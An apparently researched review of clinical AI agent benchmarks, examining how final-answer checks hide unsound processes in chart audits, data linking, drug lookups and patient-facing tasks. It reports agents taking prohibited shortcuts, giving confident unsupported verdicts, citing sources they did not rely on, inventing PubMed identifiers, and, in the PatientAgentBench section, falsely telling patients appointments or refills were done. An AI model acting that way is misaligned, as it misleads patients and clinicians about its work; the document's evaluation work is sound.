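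A system's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it does on any single kind of audit. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first in at least one scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score on the CT question, 93%, although it was among the weakest systems overall. With only 30 cases per scenario, chance accounts for some of these differences in rank.

The published rates imply that about 1,150 of the 12,000 runs reached the correct verdict and also took a prohibited step. Chatrath and colleagues count these runs but don't describe any of them, even in the appendices, so it's hard to tell how serious a typical shortcut was. In the one case they follow in detail, most systems had a different problem and gave a definite verdict that the chart couldn't support.

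### The sample nobody took

The patient had cirrhosis and came to hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, a confusion caused by toxins that a failing liver no longer clears. An episode usually has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating that trigger. The audit question was whether the chart shows a trigger and whether the staff checked the likely candidates (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *CliniCARE-Bench*, a post about the benchmark on Scale AI's website).

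The chart showed several possible triggers, since the patient had stopped taking the medicine that removes the toxins and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. Fluid had also collected in the abdomen. In such a patient this fluid can be infected, and infection is the most dangerous trigger. A doctor has to draw some of the fluid with a needle to confirm or rule out an infection. Nobody did so during the admission, so the reference verdict is "Lack of Data".

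Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, twelve Yes and one No, with stated confidences from 78% to 100%. Seven of the 13 took the same prohibited step of declaring the infection excluded without a fluid result. They relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which can rule out an infection of the abdominal fluid.

The twelve systems that answered Yes had found real triggers, and Yes would have been right if the question had only been whether a trigger was present. Five of them took no prohibited step, and their mistake was to answer half of the question. The No came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only system to point out that the staff had failed to investigate a key candidate. That gap should have led it to abstain, but it gave a definite verdict with 88% confidence.

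DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus correctly answered "Lack of Data", but the judge found that they had taken none of the required steps. By the formulas, each of these runs gets a process score of zero and full defect-free credit. DeepSeek gave its verdict a confidence of 0%, so it may have abstained by default rather than because it noticed the missing sample. Of the cases the paper describes, these are the closest to a correct verdict with a bad process, although the models omitted required steps rather than taking a prohibited shortcut.

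With a small change to the chart, the seven prohibited shortcuts would lead to the correct verdict. Suppose a doctor had sampled the fluid and found no infection, but an agent never opened that result and ruled out the infection because the blood cultures were negative. The agent would correctly answer Yes and pass a final-answer check. The same shortcut would produce the wrong verdict for the real patient.

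### Abstaining in the wrong cases

Chatrath and colleagues measure two opposite errors. The over-commitment rate is the share of cases calling for abstention in which a system gave a definite verdict. The over-abstention rate is the share of cases with a definite reference verdict in which the system abstained. Over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. Over-commitment was higher in all 16 systems, and the researchers conclude that every system abstains too little.

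For some systems, though, the counts behind these rates suggest that the main problem is abstaining in the wrong cases. The published figures imply that 150 of the 750 cases called for abstention and 600 didn't. Claude Opus 5 over-committed in 32.0% of the 150, or 48 cases, and over-abstained in 10.5% of the 600, or 63 cases. It therefore abstained 165 times, more than the reference's 150. Six other systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also abstained more often than the reference. Sending all 165 of Opus 5's abstentions to a clinician would have caught 102 of the 150 unsettled cases, but the clinician would also have had to review 63 that the chart could settle.

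Chatrath and colleagues add that the pattern holds in a smaller set of 148 cases with a larger share of abstentions. But those figures come from the same runs, so they don't confirm the result independently.

Some over-commitment may also come from rules the contestants never saw. In the CT scenario, an agent that finds a single normal creatinine value and answers No has over-committed, but the two-value requirement for a No isn't in the question. A careful doctor might well ask for a second value, but many doctors probably wouldn't know that the benchmark requires one.

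Models that abstained well didn't always take few shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment rate, 21.3%, but the largest loss from shortcuts.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

Agents had to cite the patient records and policy passages behind their verdicts. They almost never invented a record. Between 98.5% and 100% of the record identifiers in their reports matched something the agent had retrieved during the run.

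The judge split each report into single claims and checked whether the cited evidence supported each one. It found 87% to 97% of claims supported, depending on the system. Among the rest, claims that the evidence failed to confirm outnumbered those it contradicted by between three and five to one. More accurate systems didn't have better-supported claims.

These scores varied little among models from the same company and more between companies, which Chatrath and colleagues attribute to the harness. But each company's harness ran only that company's models, so similarities in training could explain the pattern just as well. In a better test, Chatrath and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on three harnesses and found little difference in accuracy or process scores, but they don't report its citation scores for those harnesses.

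The policy citations were weaker. At least 95% pointed to a real passage, but that passage supported the claim in only 47% to 81% of cases. The reports also cited only 41% to 70% of the documents that governed the question.

When Chatrath and colleagues removed the policy corpus for five systems, accuracy changed by at most 4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A test with 148 cases could easily have missed a modest effect. The models may also have known the guidelines already, in which case a policy citation is weak evidence of how the agent reached its verdict.

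### More effort and more attempts

Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, scored 71.6% on the 148 cases at low effort and 72.3% at both medium and high effort, although it produced 72% more output at high effort than at low. Its process score rose from 65.0% to 69.7%, which could be due to chance. The test covered only one model and a small set of cases, so it doesn't rule out a gain of a few points.

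Repeated runs give a more useful result. Five systems tried each of the 148 cases three times. Their average accuracy was between 60.6% and 72.7%, but the share of cases they got right all three times was 8.3 to 12.6 points lower. This drop can come only from cases that a system got right on some attempts and wrong on others, because a case it gets wrong every time adds nothing to either figure. The post by Chatrath and colleagues on Scale AI's website is therefore wrong to attribute the drop mostly to systems repeating the same wrong answer.

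The systems still gave the same wrong verdict on all three attempts in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases, which account for 48% to 64% of their wrong answers. A clinic that ran an agent three times and reviewed every disagreement would therefore find roughly half of the errors. When all three attempts agreed, the verdict was wrong in 18% to 30% of cases.

### Who set the verdicts

Most of the reference verdicts come from language models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all 750 cases in their own companies' harnesses, with access to the full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. All three agreed on 556 cases, and two of the three agreed on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, where each model gave a different verdict.

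GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 helped set the reference answers. The first two were also tested against those answers, as was Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5. GPT-5.5 finished first and Opus 5 second. They may be the best models tested, but a model also scores higher if it misreads charts in the same way as the models that set the reference. Chatrath and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5's vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases. It could still have changed the reference answer in some of the 183 split cases.

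Clinicians checked a sample of 75 cases, one clinician per case. Five of these had no majority verdict, and the clinicians agreed with the reference in 64 of the other 70 (kappa 0.87). They agreed in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of the 24 split ones. If the sample is typical, a clinician would dispute about 46 of the 750 reference verdicts (6%), which is enough to matter when the top seven systems are within 3.4 points of each other.

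The clinicians saw the three systems' reports but not the charts, so they would have missed any laboratory result that all three systems overlooked. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the design to reserve the clinicians' time for medical judgment.

It also weakens another piece of their evidence. Two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases, and each agreed more closely with the reference (kappa 0.87 and 0.81) than with the other clinician (0.69). Chatrath and colleagues count this in the reference's favour, but both clinicians had just read the three reports the reference came from, which may have moved their answers closer to it.

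### Who graded the steps

GPT-5.5 helped set the verdicts, was one of the systems tested, and was also the main judge of the rubric and the citations. To check its grades, Chatrath and colleagues had a panel of five model judges grade every trajectory three times. The judges disagreed noticeably on 16% of the rubric's criteria, with a kappa of about 0.65, but a system's overall score hardly depended on which judge graded it. Experts had independently found the most disputed criteria too vague, and clinicians are to revise them. Agreement on whether a policy passage supported a claim was higher, with a kappa of about 0.86.

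GPT-5.5 was the only judge of whether the patient evidence supported each claim and whether a report covered the required findings. When it graded 200 reports a second time, it repeated 97.9% of its decisions about required findings, and its scores for supported claims changed by at most 0.02. Its grading is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong or biased in the same way each time.

The OpenAI systems had the best-supported claims, which raises the question of whether GPT-5.5, as the judge, favours its own company's models. Chatrath and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 itself ranked only fourth among the five OpenAI systems. This is evidence that it doesn't favour its own reports, but it could still favour a style that all five share. They leave a test with an independent judge to future work.

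Clinicians reviewed the reference verdicts and the reports behind them but not the tested agents' steps, so none of these checks compares the rubric grades with a clinician's. In the hospital-stay study by Chen and colleagues, the model judge flagged about twice as many decisions as the clinicians did. If GPT-5.5 also flagged more prohibited steps than clinicians would have, the true loss from shortcuts is smaller than the measured 4.8 to 14.8 points.

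The grading rule for long runs may add to this. When a report and its trajectory are too long to grade at once, the judge reads them in parts and counts a step as taken if any part seems to show it. A long trajectory therefore creates more chances for both false accusations and undeserved credit. Chatrath and colleagues don't say how many runs this affected.

The rubric can also miss shortcuts, because the judge looks only for the three to eight that the clinicians listed for each scenario. If an agent answers the CT question correctly but takes its baseline from a different patient's chart, and the list doesn't include that shortcut, the run could lose points for a missing step and still count as defect-free.

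## Analyses drawn from the wrong patient, admission or time

Clinical agents, like people, can take information from the wrong patient's chart. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a man whose heart had stopped. His team let him die because of a "do not resuscitate" order that belonged to another patient, whose record someone had opened by mistake. In the one study here that counted both wrong-patient and wrong-admission errors, however, agents usually found the right patient but used the wrong hospital stay.

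### Matching a scan to a stay

A research database such as MIMIC-IV gives each patient, hospital admission and intensive care stay its own number. X-rays and ECGs have their own study numbers. Some of these studies come with the patient's number and a time but no admission number, so an analyst has to use the times to work out which admission they belong to.

In a hypothetical case, a woman leaves hospital at noon and returns to the emergency department that evening. She has a chest X-ray at 10 p.m. and is admitted to a ward at 11.30 p.m. The X-ray belongs to her second stay, although it was taken before that stay officially began. A program that searches only between admission and discharge will miss it, while one that accepts any X-ray within a day of a stay will attach it to both stays.

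Such duplicates can change a result. Suppose 5 of 20 admissions (25%) have an abnormal X-ray, and the program also attaches two of those X-rays to two neighbouring admissions that had none. The rate becomes 7 in 20, or 35%. But if the question was only whether the rate exceeds 20%, the answer is still right and will pass a final-answer check.

A single event, such as a blood test, can also have several times: when a doctor orders it, when a nurse draws the sample and when the result arrives. If the nurse draws the sample 23 hours after admission and the result takes two hours, the result arrives after the first day has ended. An agent that predicts deterioration from first-day evidence and selects results by draw time would be using information that no doctor had by the end of that day.

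### Scoring the files behind an answer

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of linking. The agents analyze data and do not advise on care. Each of the 126 tasks includes records on one target patient and a comparison group, drawn from MIMIC-IV and its companion databases of notes, chest X-rays, ECGs and heart ultrasounds. In one task, the agent must determine whether adding other kinds of data to the coded records improves a prediction of deterioration after the first 24 hours.

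The agent writes and runs its own code, then submits a final answer along with the files it is based on, such as the list of included patients and the table that matches studies to stays. For each task, Zhu and colleagues wrote a reference program, hidden from the agent, that carries out the analysis under fixed rules. These programs average 37 operations. The packages include ready-made labels and measurements for the scans, so most of the agents' failures don't come from misreading images.

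Three scores measure whether the code ran, whether the answer was right and whether the analysis was sound. Execution success means the run finished and the system accepted the submission. Final-answer accuracy measures whether the answer matches the reference. A strict pass requires the right answer plus complete, readable files that contain the right patients and records and pass the task's validation checks.

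The best system was GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness:

| What the task analyses | Tasks | Execution success | Correct answer | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's whole history | 32 | 90.6% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| A hospital admission | 32 | 100.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| An intensive-care stay | 31 | 96.8% | 61.3% | 19.4% |
| A single event or study | 31 | 58.1% | 51.6% | 38.7% |
| Overall | 126 | 86.4% | 54.0% | 29.4% |

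The system answered 68 tasks correctly, but only 37 of those answers had a valid workflow behind them. The other 31 would pass a final-answer check. The gap was widest for intensive-care stays, where 13 of 19 correct answers came from an invalid analysis. The system finished far fewer event tasks than intensive-care tasks but produced twice as many valid analyses on the event tasks, so execution success was a poor guide to validity.

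More computation can also raise the answer score without making the analyses sounder. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code answered 21.3% of tasks correctly, and a simple framework that repairs its own code answered 15.0%. Claude Code used at least 16 times as many tokens, but both had a strict pass rate of 7.9%.

### Correct answers that may have needed no data

Zhu and colleagues analysed the failures of ten weaker set-ups in detail, pairing GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash with five standard agent frameworks each. Of the 1,260 runs, 194 ended in a correct answer, but 111 of those (57%) had an invalid workflow.

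The 126 tasks come from 20 templates, each applied to six or seven patients. All the correct answers came from four of the templates. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Template | Runs | Correct answers | Strict passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find patterns among admissions | 60 | 55 (91.7%) | 0 |
| Predict an outcome around a heart tracing | 60 | 59 (98.3%) | 27 |
| Predict an outcome from the whole history | 60 | 51 (85.0%) | 35 |
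| Predict deterioration after 24 hours | 70 | 29 (41.4%) | 21 |

The pattern template had the most striking result, with 55 correct answers and no valid analyses. Zhu and colleagues note that their checks can't distinguish a chance match from an answer that would stay the same whichever admissions the agent used. Models may also be able to guess the answer from the question, as a baseline in the same study suggests.

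One baseline gives a model the question and the answer format but no patient data. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 5 of the 32 admission tasks correctly this way, and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 6. Neither answered any other task correctly. With the data, Luna's five set-ups answered only 6 to 8 admission tasks correctly, and Gemini's 9 to 11. The pattern template has six tasks, all about admissions, and its answer is a label, which is easier to guess than a number. The models probably guessed the answers to these tasks. If so, about half of the 111 hidden failures come from a question that a model can often answer without the patient data.

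The other 56 come from the three prediction templates and have a different cause. In five of them, the agent broke the rules for building or testing its model. In the other 51, the model was too weak. Zhu and colleagues measure this mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. A model that guesses scores 0.5. To pass, the agent's models must satisfy

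$$\text{AUROC} \ge \max(0.50,\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{ref}} - 0.10)$$

where $\text{AUROC}_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference model. If the reference scores 0.78, a model with 0.60 fails, even if its prediction for the target patient happens to match. Relying on such a model would be unwise, but the agent may have used the right patient's records throughout.

None of the 111 first failed because of a missing or badly formatted file, so strict file requirements did not produce the 57%. The published checks show that 55 of the 194 correct answers, or 28%, rested on the wrong records, not the full 57%. There is no similar breakdown for the best system's 31 invalid analyses.

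### Where the analyses went wrong

To locate the failures, Zhu and colleagues applied a series of checks to the 1,010 runs on tasks other than prediction. A run counted at each check only if it had passed all the earlier ones.

| Check | Runs that passed it and all earlier ones | Runs that first failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Files complete and readable | 932 | 78 |
| Right patient | 899 | 33 |
| Right admission, stay or study | 59 | 840 |
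| Right time window | 57 | 2 |
| Valid analysis | 0 | 57 |

Only 78 runs failed on format, and few others failed the patient check, as expected, since each task names its target patient. Many more failed the episode check, which requires the agent to have selected the right admissions, stays and studies. In the errors that Zhu and colleagues inspected, agents compared heart ultrasounds that weren't consecutive or linked one chest X-ray to several admissions. In one template, 33 of 60 submissions listed the same episode more than once.

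The table counts only each run's first failure, so it can understate time errors. Only two runs first failed at the time-window check, but 951 had already failed an earlier check. The 55 correct answers from the pattern template all first failed at the episode check, and all of them also had time errors. A developer who fixed only the episode errors might see many of the same runs fail at the next check.

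Counting every failed check overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one mistake can cause several failures. Selecting the wrong set of admissions, for example, can make the time windows, the patient group and the statistics all wrong. For the 111 runs with correct answers but invalid workflows, the published categories add up to 330 failures, about three per run.

The episode check may be too strict, because it compares the agent's records with one reference program, and a sensible analyst might link some studies differently. However, the task instructions state the selection rules, and the best system achieved 37 strict passes, so an agent can satisfy the checks on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested no human data scientists, so how many passes a careful person would get is unknown. They also chose tasks that had proved difficult before and ran most of them once per system.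 One of the paper's tables still has a note that its citations need verification, which suggests the paper is an early draft.

An exploratory analysis of 600 runs supports the view that linking admissions, stays and studies is the main difficulty. The strict pass rate was about 20 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the amount of linking a task required (95% interval 10 to 30). The researchers rated that amount themselves, and with only 20 templates, some other difficulty of the same tasks could explain the result.

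### A query without a sort order

Agents can use data from the wrong time even in a much simpler task, such as looking up the latest potassium value. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, examined how agents failed on MedAgentBench, a simulated EHR from Stanford. The agents request records through FHIR, a standard for exchanging data between hospital software, and can ask for the results to be sorted by date. They often left out the sorting instruction and then reported an older value as the latest one. In other runs, they said there was no recent potassium value when the chart contained one.

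Suppose a patient's latest potassium is 3.0, below the normal range of 3.5 to 5.5, and the agent must order a supplement if the value is low. If the agent reads an old value of 4.1 instead, it orders nothing, and a final-answer check catches the mistake. If the old value is 3.2, the agent orders the supplement and passes the check despite the same mistake.

Mantravadi and colleagues then wrote 600 new tasks and tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Telling the agents to sort by date raised their success at simple lookups from 42.5% and 54.5% to 100%. The instruction didn't solve the harder time problems. GPT-4o-mini correctly calculated an average over the past 24 hours in 28% of tasks, and Claude did so in 64%. In the earlier failures, agents had often left out some of the values in the window.

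The exact success rates may not be reliable. The paper calls them "projected", so the agents may not have run every task. It also describes potassium values of 2.0 to 2.2 as borderline, although they are far below its own normal range, and gives them in a unit that fits magnesium better. The sorting error is easy to understand and fix, but the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Sorting helps only if the agent searches the right type of record. FHIR stores visits, orders, drugs and results as separate types of record that link to each other. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about patient charts in this format, agents frequently searched the wrong type. On medication questions, they consistently failed to follow the link from an order to the record it pointed to.

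### A failed search that gave the right answer

When a search finds nothing, it is especially hard to tell from the answer whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built charts to separate the two cases. They work at Oracle, which sells EHR software. From 225 computer-generated patients, they made 18,000 tasks in matched families, each of which keeps the patient and question the same but changes the evidence in the chart.

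One question might be whether a patient received a vaccine at the latest completed visit. The right label is "supported" if the chart has a record of a completed vaccination, "refuted" if it has a record marked "not done", "conflicting evidence" if it has both, and "insufficient evidence" if it has no relevant record.

A program replays the correct search on every chart to confirm its label, but this doesn't show whether the charts in a family are comparable. When Cuturrufo and colleagues planted faults, such as changed question wording or a different record number in one chart, replay accepted all 1,536 charts in the test. Comparing the charts within each family exposed all 192 faulty families and accepted all 192 sound ones. These were faults in the benchmark's own tasks, not mistakes by agents, but they matter because a tester could otherwise blame the agent for a difference caused by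 the question.

FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so an agent that searches for "completed" visits finds none. In another experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna each task with and without a hint about this. Strict success rose from 40.7% without the hint to 51.3% with it. To count as a strict success, an answer needs the right label, the right citations and, where the task requires one, a complete search.

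In the 900 cases where the right label was "insufficient evidence", the hint raised the number of runs that found the visit from 661 to all 900, but the share with the correct label fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the hint, some runs were right by accident, because they never found the visit, saw no vaccine record and so answered "insufficient evidence". Once they found the visit, they had to interpret the chart and often got it wrong.

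The counts fit this explanation. With the hint, 226 labels changed from right to wrong, 170 of them in cases where the agent found the visit only with the hint. So at least 38% of the 443 labels that were correct without the hint came from runs that had missed the visit. The hint made no clear difference to the labels in cases where the agent found the visit both times. A team that checked only the labels in these 900 cases would have removed a hint that helped the agent find the right visit.

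A repeat with 48 new patients showed the same pattern for Luna and for GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model. The hint had no clear effect on strict success for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Without the hint, Qwen already found the visit in over 99% of runs.

As in CliniCARE-Bench, some of the wrong answers may come from rules the agents never saw. In another test, on edited charts of 74 real patients, Luna gave the correct label in 1 of 148 cases of missing evidence. When Cuturrufo and colleagues supplied the full rules for reading each record's status, it labeled all 148 correctly. Two clinical reviewers agreed with each other on 22 of 24 selected cases, so the rules seem reasonable.

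### Codes copied into the wrong record

In these tests, the chart consistently identified one patient. Baydili and colleagues cite a 2026 journal article by Klang, Glicksberg and others, *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*, about what happens when a chart contains conflicting details about whose it is. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, which seems to be the preprint of that article, describes an experiment with emergency department records from MIMIC-IV.

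The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of visit records into the patient's record. They could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure, or abstain. Each batch had ten visits by the same patient. In some batches, the researchers tampered with one visit by swapping in another patient's whole header, changing one digit of the medical record number or shifting the age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

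The agents usually copied the code anyway. GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" for a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, but it gave no response in 12.6% of cases, which could be abstentions or failures to finish. All three models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

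A check that compares the stored code with the code in the header would mark these copies as correct. But the code is in the wrong patient's record, so later readers would see someone else's diagnosis. The smaller changes are more ambiguous, because a wrong digit or age may be a typing error in the right patient's record. An agent should still flag these changes, since it can't tell whether it has a typing error or the wrong patient.

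Every mismatch was planted, so the results measure how well agents notice such errors, not how often hospital records contain them. Hospitals also don't have to rely on the model to notice, because ordinary software can compare the record numbers before each write and stop the agent if any digit differs.

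## Drug answers that the consulted sources do not support

A chart lists the medicines a patient takes, but an agent may have to consult a drug label to find out whether a new one is safe. The label is the official prescribing text, with sections on doses, side effects and patients who shouldn't take the drug. Agents can misread labels just as they misread charts. They can also answer drug questions without a label, because language models learn a lot about drugs in training. An agent may therefore fail to find a label, give the right answer anyway and cite the label as its source.

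### From a question to a label

*TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a treatment agent with 211 tools, many of which look up one section of a US drug label. The agent runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was trained further to use these tools.

*MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent gets from a question to an answer. The main model first rewrites the question as a description of the information it needs. A smaller model compares this with the tools' descriptions and returns the ten closest matches. The main model picks from these and fills in the parameters, such as the drug's name. It then keeps calling tools and receiving results until it answers.

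Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a certain tablet. The current label rules this out, so the right answer is No. The agent can go wrong at any step and still answer No:

| Step | Error | Why the answer can still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Write the query | The agent looks up a similar drug or the wrong section. | The similar drug has the same warning. |
| Receive the text | The search returns nothing. | The model remembers the warning from training. |
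| Select a passage | The agent receives the warning but ignores it. | It guesses No because many drugs are risky for weak kidneys. |
| Answer | The agent cites a passage that contradicts its answer. | The passage comes from an old label, and the model remembers the current rule. |

Cofala and colleagues found some of these errors in TxAgent's runs. The agent repeated calls because it had used the wrong parameter name, chose an unsuitable tool when a better one was on its list, and received text that lacked the information it needed. They describe these problems as recurring but give no counts.

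Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, counted TxAgent's failures on 413 multiple-choice questions with known answers. By their percentages, 48 of the 73 failures were reasoning or retrieval errors, 14 were answers that the software couldn't read, and 9 broke the format instructions. In the vast majority of the 48, the agent had retrieved enough evidence but didn't base its answer on it. The counts are approximate, since 73 failures would mean an accuracy of 82%, while the paper elsewhere gives TxAgent 92% on its validation set. They also cover only wrong answers, so they leave out runs in which the agent ignored the evidence but still answered correctly.

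### An audit of 2,079 questions

Xie and Zhang's questions come from *CURE-Bench*, a 2025 competition on choosing drugs and planning treatments. The organisers published the answers for a practice set but not for the test sets, so a team could learn its overall test score without knowing which of its answers were right.

In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited their own entry to the competition. *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) describes the agent they entered. A planner lists the facts it needs and proposes tool calls. A tool agent then queries drug labels and other databases, and the system condenses the results into short notes with their sources. Finally, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on such questions picks an answer.

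According to *Plan-Act-Verify Biomedical Reasoning*, a project page on co-author Ruize Ma's website, the model receives at most ten notes, all from successful calls. It combines them with the planner's analysis and outputs one letter as its answer. The "verify" pass therefore chooses the answer, and no later stage checks it against the sources.

The agent scored 0.696 on the hidden test set. Demirhan and colleagues reviewed the tool-call logs, answer letters and written explanations for 2,079 questions. They found that 342,515 calls had failed because a required parameter was missing, as when an agent requests a drug label without naming the drug. These made up more than 99% of all failed calls.

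That is about 165 incomplete calls per question. A number this high suggests a fault in the program, perhaps a loop that keeps sending the same incomplete request, rather than 165 separate bad decisions by the model. If so, one repair could remove nearly all of them. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of successful calls. Some calls probably helped, because the same model scored only 0.671 without tools.

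The audit also covered 155 repeated questions, and the agent gave different letters in 154 cases. Instability alone is unlikely to explain this result, which Demirhan and colleagues call extreme instability. If each case was a pair of questions with the same four options in the same order, an agent guessing at random would have repeated its letter in about 39 of the 155 pairs. An agent that was right 69.6% of the time would have repeated its letter in at least about 60 pairs, because it would have answered both copies correctly that often.

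A single match is easier to explain if the options were reordered, because two different letters could then stand for the same drug. An auditor should compare the drugs the agent chose rather than the letters. The check is still worth making because accuracy usually fell when Cofala and colleagues rearranged the options for several models, which means some answers depended on the order.

Demirhan and colleagues could not separate supported correct answers from unsupported ones. They could tell from their logs which questions had no successful call, but not whether the agent had answered those questions correctly. A successful call doesn't prove that the answer is supported, because the returned text may concern the wrong drug or contradict the answer. Someone would have to read the text to check, and the audit used no additional annotations.

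The overall score can still give a minimum. If an agent answers $N$ questions with accuracy $a$, and $U$ of its answers lack support, the number of correct but unsupported answers is at least

$$U - (1-a)N$$

because the agent gave only $(1-a)N$ wrong answers in total. If the score of 0.696 applies to the 2,079 audited questions, about 632 answers were wrong. If 1,000 answers had lacked support, at least 368 of those would have been correct. With 632 or fewer unsupported answers, the minimum is zero, and only the hidden answers could settle the matter.

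### When the model already knows the answer

A failed lookup may not change the answer, because the models can often answer these questions correctly without tools. Tools raised the score of the standard GPT-4.1 from 0.520 to 0.543 and that of the specially trained version from 0.671 to 0.696. Across all the models the team tried, the average gain was 1.9 percentage points. Xie and Zhang report a larger effect for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 71.0% without web search and 81.3% with it, but most of its correct answers still didn't depend on a search.

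Answering from memory is harmless when the fact is well established and the agent doesn't claim to have looked it up. The clinician then knows the answer is unchecked and can consult the drug label. A failed search also does little harm if the agent reports it.

An agent misleads the clinician when it adds a citation to an answer that it remembered or guessed. The citation suggests that the agent has checked its answer against the drug label, so a busy doctor may not check it. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, call this risk "apparent transparency". As a rough guide, if Gemini's scores held in practice, a doctor who believed that the model had searched would expect about 19 wrong answers in 100, but would get about 29 if it had answered from memory.

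The danger is greatest when the model's knowledge is out of date. The US regulator approved the cancer drug Bizengri in December 2024, a year after the training data of TxAgent's base model ended. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the agent retrieved the label and correctly named the two cancers that the drug treats. If the lookup had failed, the model would have had no knowledge of the approval, but it could still have written a confident answer and cited the label. With an older drug, the model may have learned a dose that the manufacturer has since changed.

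A model may give a correct answer and cite a real source but still have relied on memory, so an auditor has to test whether the source affected the answer. *FDARxBench* (2026) has models answer questions about drug labels both with and without the label text. When they have the text, they must list the passages that best support the answer or reply that the label doesn't answer the question. An auditor then needs to read those passages, because a real passage may not support the claim, as with many policy citations in CliniCARE-Bench.

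Another test is to remove the warning from a copy of the label and ask again. If the agent gives the same answer and still cites the label, the citation is not evidence that the answer came from the label. Newer agents may pass such tests more often. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026) presents ATHENA-R1, which was rewarded in training for gathering evidence and grounding its reasoning in tool results.

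### Actions that never took place

An agent can describe a drug's side effects correctly without looking them up, but it needs a tool call to renew a prescription. If it reports a renewal and the log contains no matching call, the report is false. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested patient-facing agents and found such false reports.

The researchers, who work at Amazon, ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios, in which another language model played the patient. The agents had 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read each conversation and its tool log and scored six aspects from 1 to 5. An average of 3 or more was a pass.

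Qwen3-Next-80B frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when no tool had run. Qwen3-235B was the other main offender. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe how common the false claims were in words rather than counts, so the pass rates are the nearest available figures:

| Model | Passed on task completion | Passed on workflow accuracy | Claimed actions without a tool call |
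|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 73% | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 72% | One of the two main offenders |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 58% | Frequently |

The task-completion score misses much of the problem. Qwen3-Next-80B passed in 93% of conversations despite its false reports, perhaps because the rubric requires an executed action only for a score of 4. Workflow accuracy captures more of the problem, but it also includes other faults, such as acting before the patient agrees. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B had almost the same workflow pass rate, although GPT-OSS-120B rarely made false claims.

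Some agents also invented clinical trials and gave them fake PubMed identifiers, the numbers that index papers in a medical database. Vatanparvar and colleagues attribute these citations to the weakest open-weight models, which were the two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-120B, but don't say which of the three produced them or how often. These citations were largely absent from the Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents. An invented identifier is easier to catch than a real citation that doesn't support the claim, because software can look up the identifier.

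Some of the Claude agents, which were among the strongest models, made a subtler mistake by booking an appointment for July 3 but telling the patient it was on July 2. A check that only confirms that a booking call was made would pass such a run, and the patient would arrive a day early.

The pass rates depend on the judges, which were also the two highest-ranked contestants. In a sample of 75 conversations, the judges' workflow scores were within one point of the clinicians' average 84% of the time, which is a lenient test on a five-point scale. The judges' scores also averaged 0.67 points lower than the clinicians', so clinicians would probably have passed more conversations.

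A clinic could avoid false reports by having its software, rather than the model, write every confirmation from the booking or refill record. The patient would then get the correct date, or no confirmation if the action never happened.

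## Failing tools, noisy records and wrong changes to the chart

An agent sometimes reports a task as done when it isn't because a tool failed. It may send a correct order, get no reply, and have to guess whether the hospital's system saved it. To study such cases, researchers cause the fault deliberately and compare the run with one in which everything worked.

### What a planted fault can show

Ordinary logs are weak evidence of how a tool error affected a run. Runs with many errors may fail more often, but the errors may not be the cause. Hard tasks need more calls, which gives errors more chances to occur, and a confused agent causes errors by sending bad requests. In a controlled experiment, the researcher gives the same agent the same task twice and plants the fault in only one run, so neither task difficulty nor agent skill can explain a difference between the runs. The researcher also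 knows what the system did before it sent each message, such as whether the server saved an order before reporting a timeout.

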